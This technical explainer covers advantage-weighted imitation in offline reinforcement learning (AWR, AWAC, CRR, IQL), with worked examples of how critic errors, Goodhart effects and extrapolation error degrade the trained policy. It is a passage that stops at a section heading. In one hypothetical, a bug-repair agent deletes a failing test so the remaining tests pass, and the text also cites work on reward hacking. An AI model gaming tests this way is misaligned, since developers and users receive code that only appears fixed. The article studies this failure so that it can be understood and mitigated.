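# How advantage-weighted imitation can exploit the errors of its learned critic

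## What advantage-weighted imitation is and where it uses a critic

Advantage-weighted imitation trains a decision-making system on records of past behaviour. The system learns to copy the recorded actions, as in ordinary imitation, but gives more weight to those that seem to have led to better results than usual. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works from rewards. It is most common in offline reinforcement learning, where the system trains on a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what happens.

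The weights usually come from a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with such weights on the logs of mediocre controllers, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to agents built on large language models. The critic's estimates can be wrong, and methods in this family differ in what the critic estimates.

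### A log of mixed quality

Suppose a developer has a log of attempts to repair bugs. Some runs come from an old version of a software agent, some from a newer one, and a few from human programmers who took over from the agent. Each run is a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The state s is all the information available before the next command: the bug report, the files opened so far, and the output of the last command. The action a is the next command. The reward is 0 until the run ends, then 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

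The return from a given step is the sum of all rewards from that step on. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The example uses γ = 1 for simplicity, so every step of a successful run has a return of 1 and every step of a failed run has a return of 0.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy μ is the one that produced the log, here a mixture of two agent versions and some people. Its state value V(s) is the average return from following μ from state s. Its action value Q(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following μ. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

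Suppose one state occurs many times in the log, in which a test has just failed. In 20% of cases the agent opens the source code of the failing function, and 80% of those runs end well. In 50% it edits the code immediately, and half of those runs end well. In the remaining 30% it repeats the test without changing anything, and 30% of those runs end well. The state's value is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the advantages of the three actions are +0.3, 0 and −0.2.

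Plain imitation, or behavioural cloning, raises the probability of every recorded action equally. Wang, Xiong and colleagues pointed out in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (2018) that it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. At best it copies μ perfectly, and a perfect copy would open the source 20% of the time and solve half the bugs. An imperfect copy can do much worse, because small mistakes lead it into states that the log hardly covers. In *AWAC* (2020), Nair, Gupta and colleagues cloned human demonstrations in which a simulated hand always opened a door, but the clone succeeded in only 10% of its attempts.

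Weighting can train a policy that beats the log's average using only actions already in the log. If the trained policy opened the source every time, the success rate from this state would rise from 50% to 80%, and people or agents have already tried that command many times. The good choices can come from different runs, so no single run needs to have a good choice at every step.

Advantage-weighted imitation doesn't require a critic. *HarnessMDP* (2026) describes a controller for language-model agents whose training weights each recorded run by its final score relative to other runs on the same task, and every decision in a run gets the same weight. This method takes little compute and is hard to get badly wrong, but it is coarse. If a run repeats a useless test three times and then succeeds, the repetitions get full credit. A critic can in principle separate the steps that helped from those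 that didn't.

### From a limit on change to a weight on each action

The exponential weight exp(A/β) comes from solving an optimisation problem. The derivation here follows *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which is where the name AWR comes from.

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy. The aim is to find a policy π that improves on μ as much as possible, and an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002) expresses the improvement through advantages:

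$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d_\pi$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The identity holds because each advantage is, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state. When the discounted advantages are added up along a trajectory, the values of later states cancel, leaving the new policy's return minus the value of the starting state.

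The trouble is that nobody knows which states the new policy will visit before running it. Peng and colleagues therefore substitute $d_\mu$, the states in the data. This is a fair approximation only while π stays close to μ, so they add a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big)\right]\le\epsilon$$

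The usual method for such problems turns the limit into a price β per unit of divergence. In a single state the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^{\mu}(s,a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + A(s,a)/β + a constant that is the same for all actions in the state. Exponentiating both sides yields the ideal policy:

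$$\pi^{*}(a|s)=\frac{\mu(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\mu(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The multiplier β is now the temperature. Strictly, the limit ε determines its value, but Peng and colleagues fix it at 0.05 in all their experiments. Some papers, including the one by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, use β for the inverse, so a high β in those papers means a low temperature here. The formula only redistributes probability among actions that the behaviour policy μ might take, so an action that μ never takes has probability zero under the ideal policy too, whatever its advantage.

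What remains is to fit a neural network π_θ to this ideal. Minimising the KL divergence from π* to π_θ amounts to maximising the average of log π_θ(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. Since π* is μ times a weight, one can draw the actions from μ, that is, from the log, and apply the weight afterwards. After dropping Z(s), the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

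where D is the dataset. This is weighted maximum likelihood: ordinary imitation with a multiplier on each example. The update never samples an action from the network, and it does not require the probabilities with which μ chose its actions, which for a log made partly by humans nobody has.

Dropping Z(s) changes how much each state counts in training but not the relative weights of actions within a state. Nair and colleagues found that estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions made results worse, with success at the door task falling from 95% to 0%. They suspect that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction. Without Z(s), subtracting V(s) matters a great deal, because otherwise high-value states would dominate training. Performance clearly dropped when Peng and colleagues removed the subtraction.

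Wang, Xiong and colleagues proved that the reweighted policy π* is at least as good as μ from every state, because it moves probability towards actions with higher advantages. The proof assumes exact advantages, but a learned critic only estimates them.

### One state at two temperatures

Applied to the failed test, with the true values from the log, the formula gives the following.

| Recorded action | Share in log | Q | A | Weight, β = 1 | New share, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | New share, β = 0.1 |
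|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 20.1 | 0.88 |
| Edit at once | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Run the test again | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Each action's new share is its share in the log times its weight, divided by Z(s), the sum of these products over all actions. Z(s) is 1.016 at temperature β = 1 and 4.558 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the policy barely changes, and its success rate from this state rises from 50% to 53% if μ chooses all later actions. At β = 0.1 the rate reaches 76%, close to the 80% from always taking the best action. An infinite β gives plain imitation, and a β near zero picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. At the β = 0.05 that Peng and colleagues use, the top weight here would be about 403, which their implementation would clip to 20.

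Lower temperatures clearly improved performance in at least one case. On replay data from TORCS, a car-racing simulator, Wang, Xiong and colleagues scored 2,710 with plain imitation, 5,583 at a temperature of 4 and 9,492 at a temperature of 1. They first divided the advantages by their typical size, because otherwise the same temperature would have different effects in different tasks.

The worked example is easier than real data because the same state recurs with different actions. In a real log of agent runs, where the state is a long transcript, hardly any state recurs exactly. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proved that if every state in the data has only one recorded action, AWR with a sufficiently flexible policy just clones the data, because any positive weight pushes that action's probability to 1. In a toy bit-flipping game built to show the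 effect, AWR's scores began to fall at only eight bits, or 1,280 possible states.

That result probably overstates the problem for networks that generalise. States almost never repeat in simulated robot control either, yet Peng and colleagues trained AWR there on fixed datasets of a million steps and matched or beat the policies that produced the data. When a network treats similar states alike, a heavily weighted action in one state can outweigh a lightly weighted action in a neighbouring state. The benefit of weighting then depends on which states the network treats as similar, which the formula does not determine.

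### Recorded returns and bootstrapping

So far we have taken the advantages as given, but in practice they have to be estimated. The most direct way is to wait until each run ends and use its recorded return, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. It reflects what actually happened but is noisy. For example, opening the source succeeds 80% of the time, but the return from any one run is either 0 or 1.

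Bootstrapping replaces the rest of the run with the critic's estimate for the next state, s′, so the training target becomes r + γV(s′). If the agent opens the source and lands in a state that the critic currently values at 0.85, the target is 0.85 whether the run went on to pass or fail. This removes much of the luck from the target and lets the critic combine information from runs that pass through similar states. However, any error in V(s′) becomes part of the target for the step before, and can then spread to earlier steps.

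TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference, blends the two. At λ = 1 it uses only the recorded return, and at λ = 0 it uses one recorded reward plus the critic's estimate of the next state's value. A smaller λ typically lowers the variance and adds bias from the critic, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains for a closely related estimator. Even at a high λ, the result can depend heavily on the critic. The original AWR uses λ = 0.95, so with twenty steps left in a run, the full recorded return has a weight of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, and the remaining 0.62 goes to terms that end in a critic estimate.

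### How the family came to learn Q

Advantage-weighted imitation began with reward-weighted regression. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) treated robot control as a problem of immediate rewards, so they didn't need a critic to estimate future ones. Kozakowski and colleagues credit the mathematical foundations of the advantage-weighted version to a 2009 paper by Neumann and Peters. In 2018, Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced MARWIL, which used the recorded return minus a learned V(s) as its advantage, and applied it to replays of human players in a mobile battle game. The original AWR of 2019 is nearly the same algorithm, with TD(λ) in place of the plain return.

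Methods that weight by returns reward luck, and better data collection does not fix this. Wang, Novikov and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Critic Regularized Regression* with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the second always pays 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first. The second arm is better, but the total weight on the first arm divided by that on the second is exp(0.1/β) + exp(−0.9/β), which exceeds 1 at every temperature β. This happens because the exponential raises the weight of lucky pulls more than it lowers the weight of unlucky ones. A critic that learned the average payoff Q of each arm would rank the second arm higher.

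Speed was the other motive. Nair and colleagues wanted to continue training online after learning from a dataset, and on a simulated running task they found AWR and MARWIL about ten times slower than methods that bootstrap a Q-function. Their method, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), keeps the AWR policy update but uses a bootstrapped Q-function as its critic. Critic-regularized regression (CRR), from the same year, is similar and also offers a cruder filter that copies an action only if its estimated advantage is positive. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Newer work such as *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still builds on it.

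| Method | What the critic estimates | How it is trained | Actions on which it is evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | No critic; the reward sets the weight | – | – |
| MARWIL | V(s) of the behaviour policy | Regression onto recorded returns | None: V takes only a state |
| Original AWR | V(s), averaged over the policies that filled the dataset | Regression onto TD(λ) returns, which bootstrap from the previous V | None: V takes only a state |
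| AWAC | Q(s,a) of the current policy | Bootstrapping from Q at the next state | Recorded actions for the weights; the current policy's actions for the targets |
| CRR | Q(s,a) of the current policy, as a distribution over returns | Bootstrapping from Q at the next state | Recorded actions for the weights; the current policy's actions for the targets and the baseline |
| IQL | Q(s,a), and V(s) as the value of the better recorded actions | V by expectile regression (an average that leans towards higher values); Q by bootstrapping from V | Recorded actions only |

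Although these methods share a policy update, they don't all share the same weakness. The original AWR has no Q-function. It computes each weight from what followed a recorded action and the value of the state, so it never estimates the value of an action that isn't in the data. An error in V(s) multiplies the weights of all actions in that state by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A critic error can favour one recorded action over another only through TD(λ), when the two actions lead to different later states and the critic overrates one of those states.

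AWAC and CRR add another route by which critic errors can affect the weights. Their target for a recorded action is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in the next state. (Kozakowski and colleagues describe AWAC as drawing a′ from the stored data, but Nair and colleagues, who introduced AWAC, say the critic evaluates the current policy.) Suppose that, after opening the source, the policy gives some probability to rewriting the whole module, which no run in the log did at that point. The Q-network still gives that action a value, and no recorded outcome can correct the value if it is wrong, a problem known as extrapolation error. The value then enters the target for opening the source, which is a recorded action, and so affects that action's weight. Nair and colleagues knew of this danger and relied on the policy staying close to the data to limit it. IQL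 removes this route by using V(s′) in the target and fitting V only to Q-values of recorded actions.

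## What it means for a policy to exploit its critic

A policy trained with weights from a critic can do badly even when its critic is accurate. Suppose the bug-repair policy learns to delete the failing test. The remaining tests pass, so the reward is 1, and a critic that predicts a return of 1 for deleting the test is correct. More data or a better critic would not help. A useful definition of critic exploitation therefore has to isolate the damage caused by the critic's errors.

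### Three gaps between what people want and a critic's estimate

For one action in one recorded run, write U for how good the run was in the judgement of the people who wanted the bug repaired, G for the recorded return, Q for the true value of the action and Q̂ for the critic's estimate. Then

$$\hat Q-U=(\hat Q-Q)+(Q-G)+(G-U)$$

The term G − U is the error in the reward. For the deleted test it is 1, because the run counts as a success in the log but people would count it as a failure.

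The term Q − G arises because a recorded return is a single outcome, whereas a value averages over everything that could have followed. *medR* (2026) points out that in intensive care, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best treatment. The same kind of luck leads return-weighted methods to the worse slot-machine arm, even with an exact V(s). A value also depends on which policy acts afterwards. Opening the source has a value of 0.8 under the behaviour policy μ, so a critic of μ that estimates 0.8 is correct, even though a better programmer might go on to succeed 95% of the time.

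Only Q̂ − Q is the critic's own error, where Q is the quantity the method is meant to estimate, such as the value under the current policy in AWAC. If a learned reward model supplies the rewards, its errors belong to G − U. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) similarly splits the error of a return estimator into a reward-model part and a value-function part.

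### The definition

Write e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) for the critic's error. Let π* be the ideal reweighted policy computed from exact advantages, and π̂ the policy that the same formula gives with the critic's estimates. Dividing one by the other removes everything that is the same for all actions in a state, including V(s), and leaves

$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\pi^{*}(a|s)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(e(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_b \pi^{*}(b|s)\exp\!\big(e(s,b)/\beta\big)}$$

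An action gains probability exactly when its factor exp(e/β) exceeds the average factor under π*. Critic exploitation is this shift in probability towards actions that the critic overrates relative to their alternatives. The shift would disappear if the critic made no errors and the data, reward and temperature stayed the same.

The failed test from the bug-repair log illustrates the definition. The true value of each action is its success rate when μ chooses all later actions: 0.8 for opening the source, 0.5 for editing at once and 0.3 for running the test again. The temperature β is 0.1.

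| Critic | Open the source | Edit at once | Run the test again | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 76% |
| Overrates all three actions by 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 76% |
| Overrates running again by 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Overrates running again by 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 40% |
| Underrates opening the source by 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 52% |
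| Overrates opening the source by 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 79% |

A policy can exploit its critic even when none of the critic's estimates is too high. If the critic underestimates the value of opening the source, the policy moves to editing at once. Exploitation can also be harmless. If the critic overestimates the advantage of the best action, the success rate rises slightly, because the exact weights at β = 0.1 leave some probability on worse actions and the error shifts some of it to the best one.

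Opryshko and colleagues offer a stricter criterion for a related problem. They say that an update induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the training reward and lowers the return under the intended one. Replacing the first return with the critic's estimate and the second with the true return gives a criterion for harmful exploitation. The update meets this criterion when the critic overrates running the test again by 0.6. The critic estimates that the success rate rises from 68% under μ to 87% under the new policy, while the true rate falls from 50% to 40%. With an error of 0.4, the new policy still succeeds more often than μ, but its success rate is 15 percentage points lower than it would be with an exact critic. The comparison with μ matters to a developer deciding whether to replace the old agent, and the comparison with an exact critic matters to one trying to improve the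 critic.

### Goodhart's law when the actions come from a log

Critic exploitation is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer behaviour. In advantage-weighted imitation, the regularity is the correlation between estimated and true advantages, and training relies on it to weight the actions being imitated. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

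Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. Actions with high estimates tend to have both high true values and lucky errors, so selecting on the estimate also selects for the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its size. If true advantages and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\mid\hat A\big]=\hat A\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

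When the errors vary as much as the true advantages do, an action with an estimated advantage of +0.3 has a true advantage of +0.15 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form of Goodhart's law cannot be avoided, and it clearly applies to a policy that reweights recorded actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to shrink each estimate. But shrinking every advantage by the same factor has the same effect as raising the temperature, and leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The correction can reorder actions only if some estimates are noisier than others. If the errors are normally distributed, the average true advantage still rises with the estimate, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can reverse this relation among the highest estimates.

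In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The ideal reweighted policy never takes an action missing from the log, so it can't choose an unlogged action that the critic overrates. This protection is only partial, because the critic may have used unseen actions in its training targets, and a new combination of recorded actions can lead to states that the log hardly covers.

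Causal Goodhart can also occur. Suppose people made half of the decisions to open the source and the agent made the other half, but the recorded state doesn't show who was working. If people then succeed 95% of the time and the agent 65%, the recorded average is 80%. A policy that copies the command but continues with the agent's skill succeeds 65% of the time. The command correlates with success partly because of who tends to use it. More data from the same log would make the 80% estimate more precise without correcting this error.

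In adversarial Goodhart, another agent games the measure. A policy in offline training can't do this because the log is fixed, but the people or systems that produced the log could if they knew how a developer would later score it. For example, an outside contributor might submit runs in which a favoured command always precedes an easy success.

### How far the comparison with reward models holds

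Developers of language models met a similar problem with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Optimising a language model too hard against a reward model makes the language model's answers worse. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

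The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model, and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Larger proxies gave smaller values of b, so the score fell more slowly. Under regressional Goodhart with normal errors, the score would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, as answers drift away from those on which the proxy was trained.

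Maximising a reward-model score with a penalty on KL divergence has the same exponential solution as advantage weighting, with the initial language model in place of μ and the score in place of the advantage. The equation for π̂ above therefore also describes how errors in the reward model shift the language model's answers.

The two cases differ in what the optimiser can reach. A language model in training writes new answers, and the reward model has to score them however odd they are. Advantage weighting can only choose among recorded actions. In the failed-test state, even a policy that always opens the source has a KL divergence of only log 5, or about 1.6, from μ. Gao and colleagues took best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. (The comparison is per decision, and small departures add up over a long run.)

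A bootstrapped critic also differs from the reward model in these experiments, which scored a finished answer and stayed fixed. An error in the critic's estimate for a late state can change the weight of an early action. The fitted curves are therefore not a reliable way to predict the temperature at which an advantage-weighted policy starts to get worse.

### Critic errors as an extra reward

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a compact account of how errors build up over time. The true value of a policy π equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

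$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. A trained critic satisfies this equation only up to some error ε at each state and action:

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]+\varepsilon(s,a)$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives an equation for Q̂ − Q that has the same form as the first, with ε where the reward was. Applying it repeatedly along the trajectory yields

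$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The estimate is the true value plus the expected discounted sum of the errors ε, so a policy that maximises the estimate acts as if its reward were r + ε. Even small errors can add up. If ε is 0.01 at every step of a very long run and γ is 0.99, the errors add 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 to the estimate, as much as a successful repair is worth.

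The derivation takes ε to be the same for every policy. The equation holds for any single policy without this assumption, as long as ε denotes the errors of that policy's critic, but the assumption matters when we compare policies. If the errors are fixed, they form one reward function, and each round of policy improvement can optimize it further. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. They think the assumption is somewhat reasonable because the errors depend mainly on the dataset, and because developers usually start each round of critic training from the previous critic, which carries its errors over. Errors that are highly correlated across policies would be enough. The assumption holds exactly in their illustrative gridworld because every error comes from a misjudged reward.

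The critic's errors need not grow from one round to the next if they change with the policy. Fresh data would correct the critic's overestimates of actions that the policy had begun to favour, which is one reason Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary overestimation in online learning. A critic retrained from a new random start may make different mistakes. The network may also fit a new policy's value function less well, so that new errors replace old ones. The policy can still exploit whatever errors exist in a given round.

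The problem is less severe in methods that train the critic once, for the behaviour policy μ. Their errors add up along the trajectories of μ, where data are plentiful and ε is likely to be small. IQL's critic also trains without reference to the policy later extracted from it, so that policy can't feed the errors it exploits back into the critic's targets. However, IQL fits V(s) to the better recorded actions, and favouring high estimates is already a mild form of optimisation.

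The equation implies that a critic with fixed errors ε favours the same behaviour as a perfect critic of the wrong reward r + ε. Critic error and reward error still have different sources and different fixes, since more data can shrink ε but can't correct a wrong reward.

### Overestimation and misranking

Measuring how far a critic's estimates exceed the true returns is a common check on the critic but a poor measure of exploitation, because an equal overestimate of all actions in a state cancels in the advantage. Opryshko and colleagues similarly point out that when the same frozen estimator scores two policies, the errors in the two scores are positively correlated and largely cancel in the comparison. Their formal guarantee doesn't rely on this cancellation, so if each score can be off by 0.1, it allows the comparison to be off by 0.2.

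The errors cancel only within a state. Suppose that one step before the failed test, the agent can either run the tests, which leads to the failed-test state with a true value of 0.5, or read a linked discussion, which leads to a state worth 0.6. The critic overrates every action in the failed-test state by 0.2 and is exact elsewhere. The policy still behaves correctly once it reaches that state. One step earlier, however, bootstrapping from these values gives 0.7 for running the tests and 0.6 for reading the discussion, so the worse option ranks higher. If the log splits evenly between the two options and β is 0.1, the error lowers the policy's probability of reading the discussion from 73% to 27%.

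An equal overestimate in every state would also cancel here, except when an action ends the run. The target for that action contains only the reward, with no estimate that could be too high. If the critic overrates all continuing states by 0.2, submitting a finished patch looks 0.2 worse relative to carrying on than it really is, and the policy learns to put it off. Whether errors affect a policy therefore depends on how they differ across the actions available in each state, including errors carried back from later states.

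### An accurate critic of the wrong reward

If the reward is wrong and the critic predicts it perfectly, e is zero everywhere and the policy has no critic error to exploit, but it can still do harm. In one of the gridworlds that Opryshko and colleagues built, the task is to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives the agent 5 points whenever it steps there. The best way to collect these points also pushes the box down, and an exact critic of the recorded reward would assign that behaviour the highest value.

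Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of harm occurs when critic error plays almost no part. They used small environments with fully known rules, so they could calculate values instead of learning them from data. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and optimised mixtures of the two with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return ended below its earlier peak. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. One of their two ways of applying pressure made each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), which is advantage weighting with an equal prior on all actions.

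Offline training on a wrong reward can also work surprisingly well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods, including IQL, on simulated walking robots and robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its own negative. On data from a partly trained policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, ATAC, a method that is explicitly pessimistic about poorly covered actions, scored 84.8 with the true reward and 94.0, 92.3 and 91.5 with the three wrong ones. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

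The results for IQL are mixed. The table gives its scores on four of the fifteen walking-robot datasets.

| Dataset | Plain imitation | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 53.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Walker2d, mixed training history | 19.3 | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.9 | 111.0 | 108.4 | 103.0 | 108.3 |
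| HalfCheetah, half expert | 67.9 | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

Whenever Li and colleagues used a wrong reward on the Hopper and Walker2d data, they removed the steps in which the robot falls over, which is why the table needs a column for deleted falls. On the mixed Walker2d data, IQL scores just as badly with the true reward once those steps are gone, so the drop from 57.7 is not evidence that the wrong rewards lowered the score. HalfCheetah runs never end early, so they needed no deletions. On HalfCheetah, the negative reward cut the score from 94.8 to 37.9, well below that of plain imitation.

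With a zero reward, an exact critic gives every action an advantage of 0, so advantage-weighted methods give every action a weight of 1, which is plain imitation. This explains the zero-reward results, and IQL's scores almost match imitation's on Hopper and the expert data. It doesn't explain why training with the negative reward beat imitation by nearly ten points on Hopper.

Li and colleagues' explanation depends on two conditions. The first is that the method is pessimistic, as many offline methods are, meaning it penalises actions whose consequences the data don't show. If the penalty is large enough, the method in effect maximises whatever reward it has while staying within the data for the whole run, a tendency they call a survival instinct. The second condition is that staying within the data leads to good behaviour. This is true in much of the Hopper data because a run stops when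 the robot falls, so long runs tend to be good runs. Li and colleagues proved that under these two conditions, and some technical ones, a policy trained on a wrong reward comes close to the best policy.

Their proof covers ATAC and several other methods but not IQL, which has no explicit pessimism, though they describe it as sometimes pessimistic enough. The effect was weaker on varied data, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways, including bad ones. They also chose the settings for each dataset and each wrong reward by the resulting true score. For IQL they picked the best of four combinations of temperature and expectile, so some information about the true reward reached the final policies.

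More recent theory relies on the same mechanism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes pessimism as an incentive to stay within the current data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) applies pessimism to datasets in which only some steps have reward labels. One part of its error bound for a pessimistic method depends on which states and actions the data cover, not on which steps are labeled. This result fits the idea that coverage can partly substitute for a reward, though the paper doesn't test IQL on wrong rewards.

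If a policy scores well with a zero reward, as in these experiments, a good benchmark score with the true reward is weak evidence that its critic ranked the actions correctly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) independently reports the same problem. On many standard datasets, replacing all rewards with zero or another constant gave results similar to or better than those with the true rewards. The reward mattered more when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks, so those datasets are a better place to look for critic exploitation, with a zero-reward run as a control.

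## How errors about unseen actions enter the training

AWAC and CRR weight only recorded actions, so neither trains its policy to copy an action missing from the data. If the critic misestimates the value of a missing action, the error can still change what the policy does, because that estimate can enter the critic's targets for recorded actions.

### From an unseen action to a recorded one

The critic's training target for a recorded action a in state s includes its rating of the action the policy proposes in the next state s′. If that rating is too high, Q(s,a) rises, which raises the advantage of a, and the policy copies a more often.

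Suppose rewards are not discounted and state s has two recorded actions, each chosen half the time. The direct action ends the run with a reward of 1.2. The detour earns no immediate reward and leads to s′, where the policy takes a recorded action worth 1 with probability 0.9 and an unseen action with probability 0.1. The unseen action is worth 0, but the critic estimates its value as 5. The critic therefore estimates the detour's value as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, while the true value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

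At a temperature β of 0.1, the detour's weight is exp((1.4 − 1.2)/0.1), or about 7.4 times the weight of the direct action.

| Policy in state s | Probability of the detour | Value according to its critic | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the log | 50% | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Weighted with exact values | 5% | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Weighted with the critic's values | 88% | 1.38 | 0.94 |

Weighting lowers the value from 1.05 to 0.94, although it was supposed to raise it to 1.19. Both actions that the policy chooses between in s are common in the data.

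The unseen action can cause this even when its probability is very low. If the policy takes it with probability p, the critic's estimate for the detour is 1 + 4p, which exceeds 1.2 once p is above 5%. The error in the target is p times the overestimate. Keeping the policy close to the data limits p but not the overestimate. A developer can sometimes cap the estimates. For example, no run in the bug-repair log earns more than 1, so a developer could easily rule out a rating of 5, but an unseen action worth 0 could still get a rating of 1.

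The update also increases the error in the next round of training. While the policy copies the log, the critic overvalues state s by 0.25. After the update it overvalues s by 0.44, because the policy now takes the overrated action more often. The critic's estimates for the individual actions haven't changed, but training now passes a larger error back to the actions that lead to s.

In s′ itself, the overrated alternative can also lower the weight of the recorded action, which is the only example that could teach the policy what to do there. In CRR, and in the AWAC implementation from *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024), the baseline for the advantage is the critic's average over the policy's own actions. That average is 1.4 in s′, so the recorded action has an estimated advantage of −0.4 and a weight of only exp(−4), or about 0.02.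 CRR's cruder filter would discard the action entirely.

Even so, the loop is weaker than in methods that train the policy to maximise the critic's rating directly. Such a method would push the policy in s′ towards the unseen action, and the estimate for the detour would rise from 1.4 towards 5. Advantage weighting gives the unseen action no weight of its own, so its high rating doesn't directly make the policy take it more often.

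### How a policy comes to propose unseen actions

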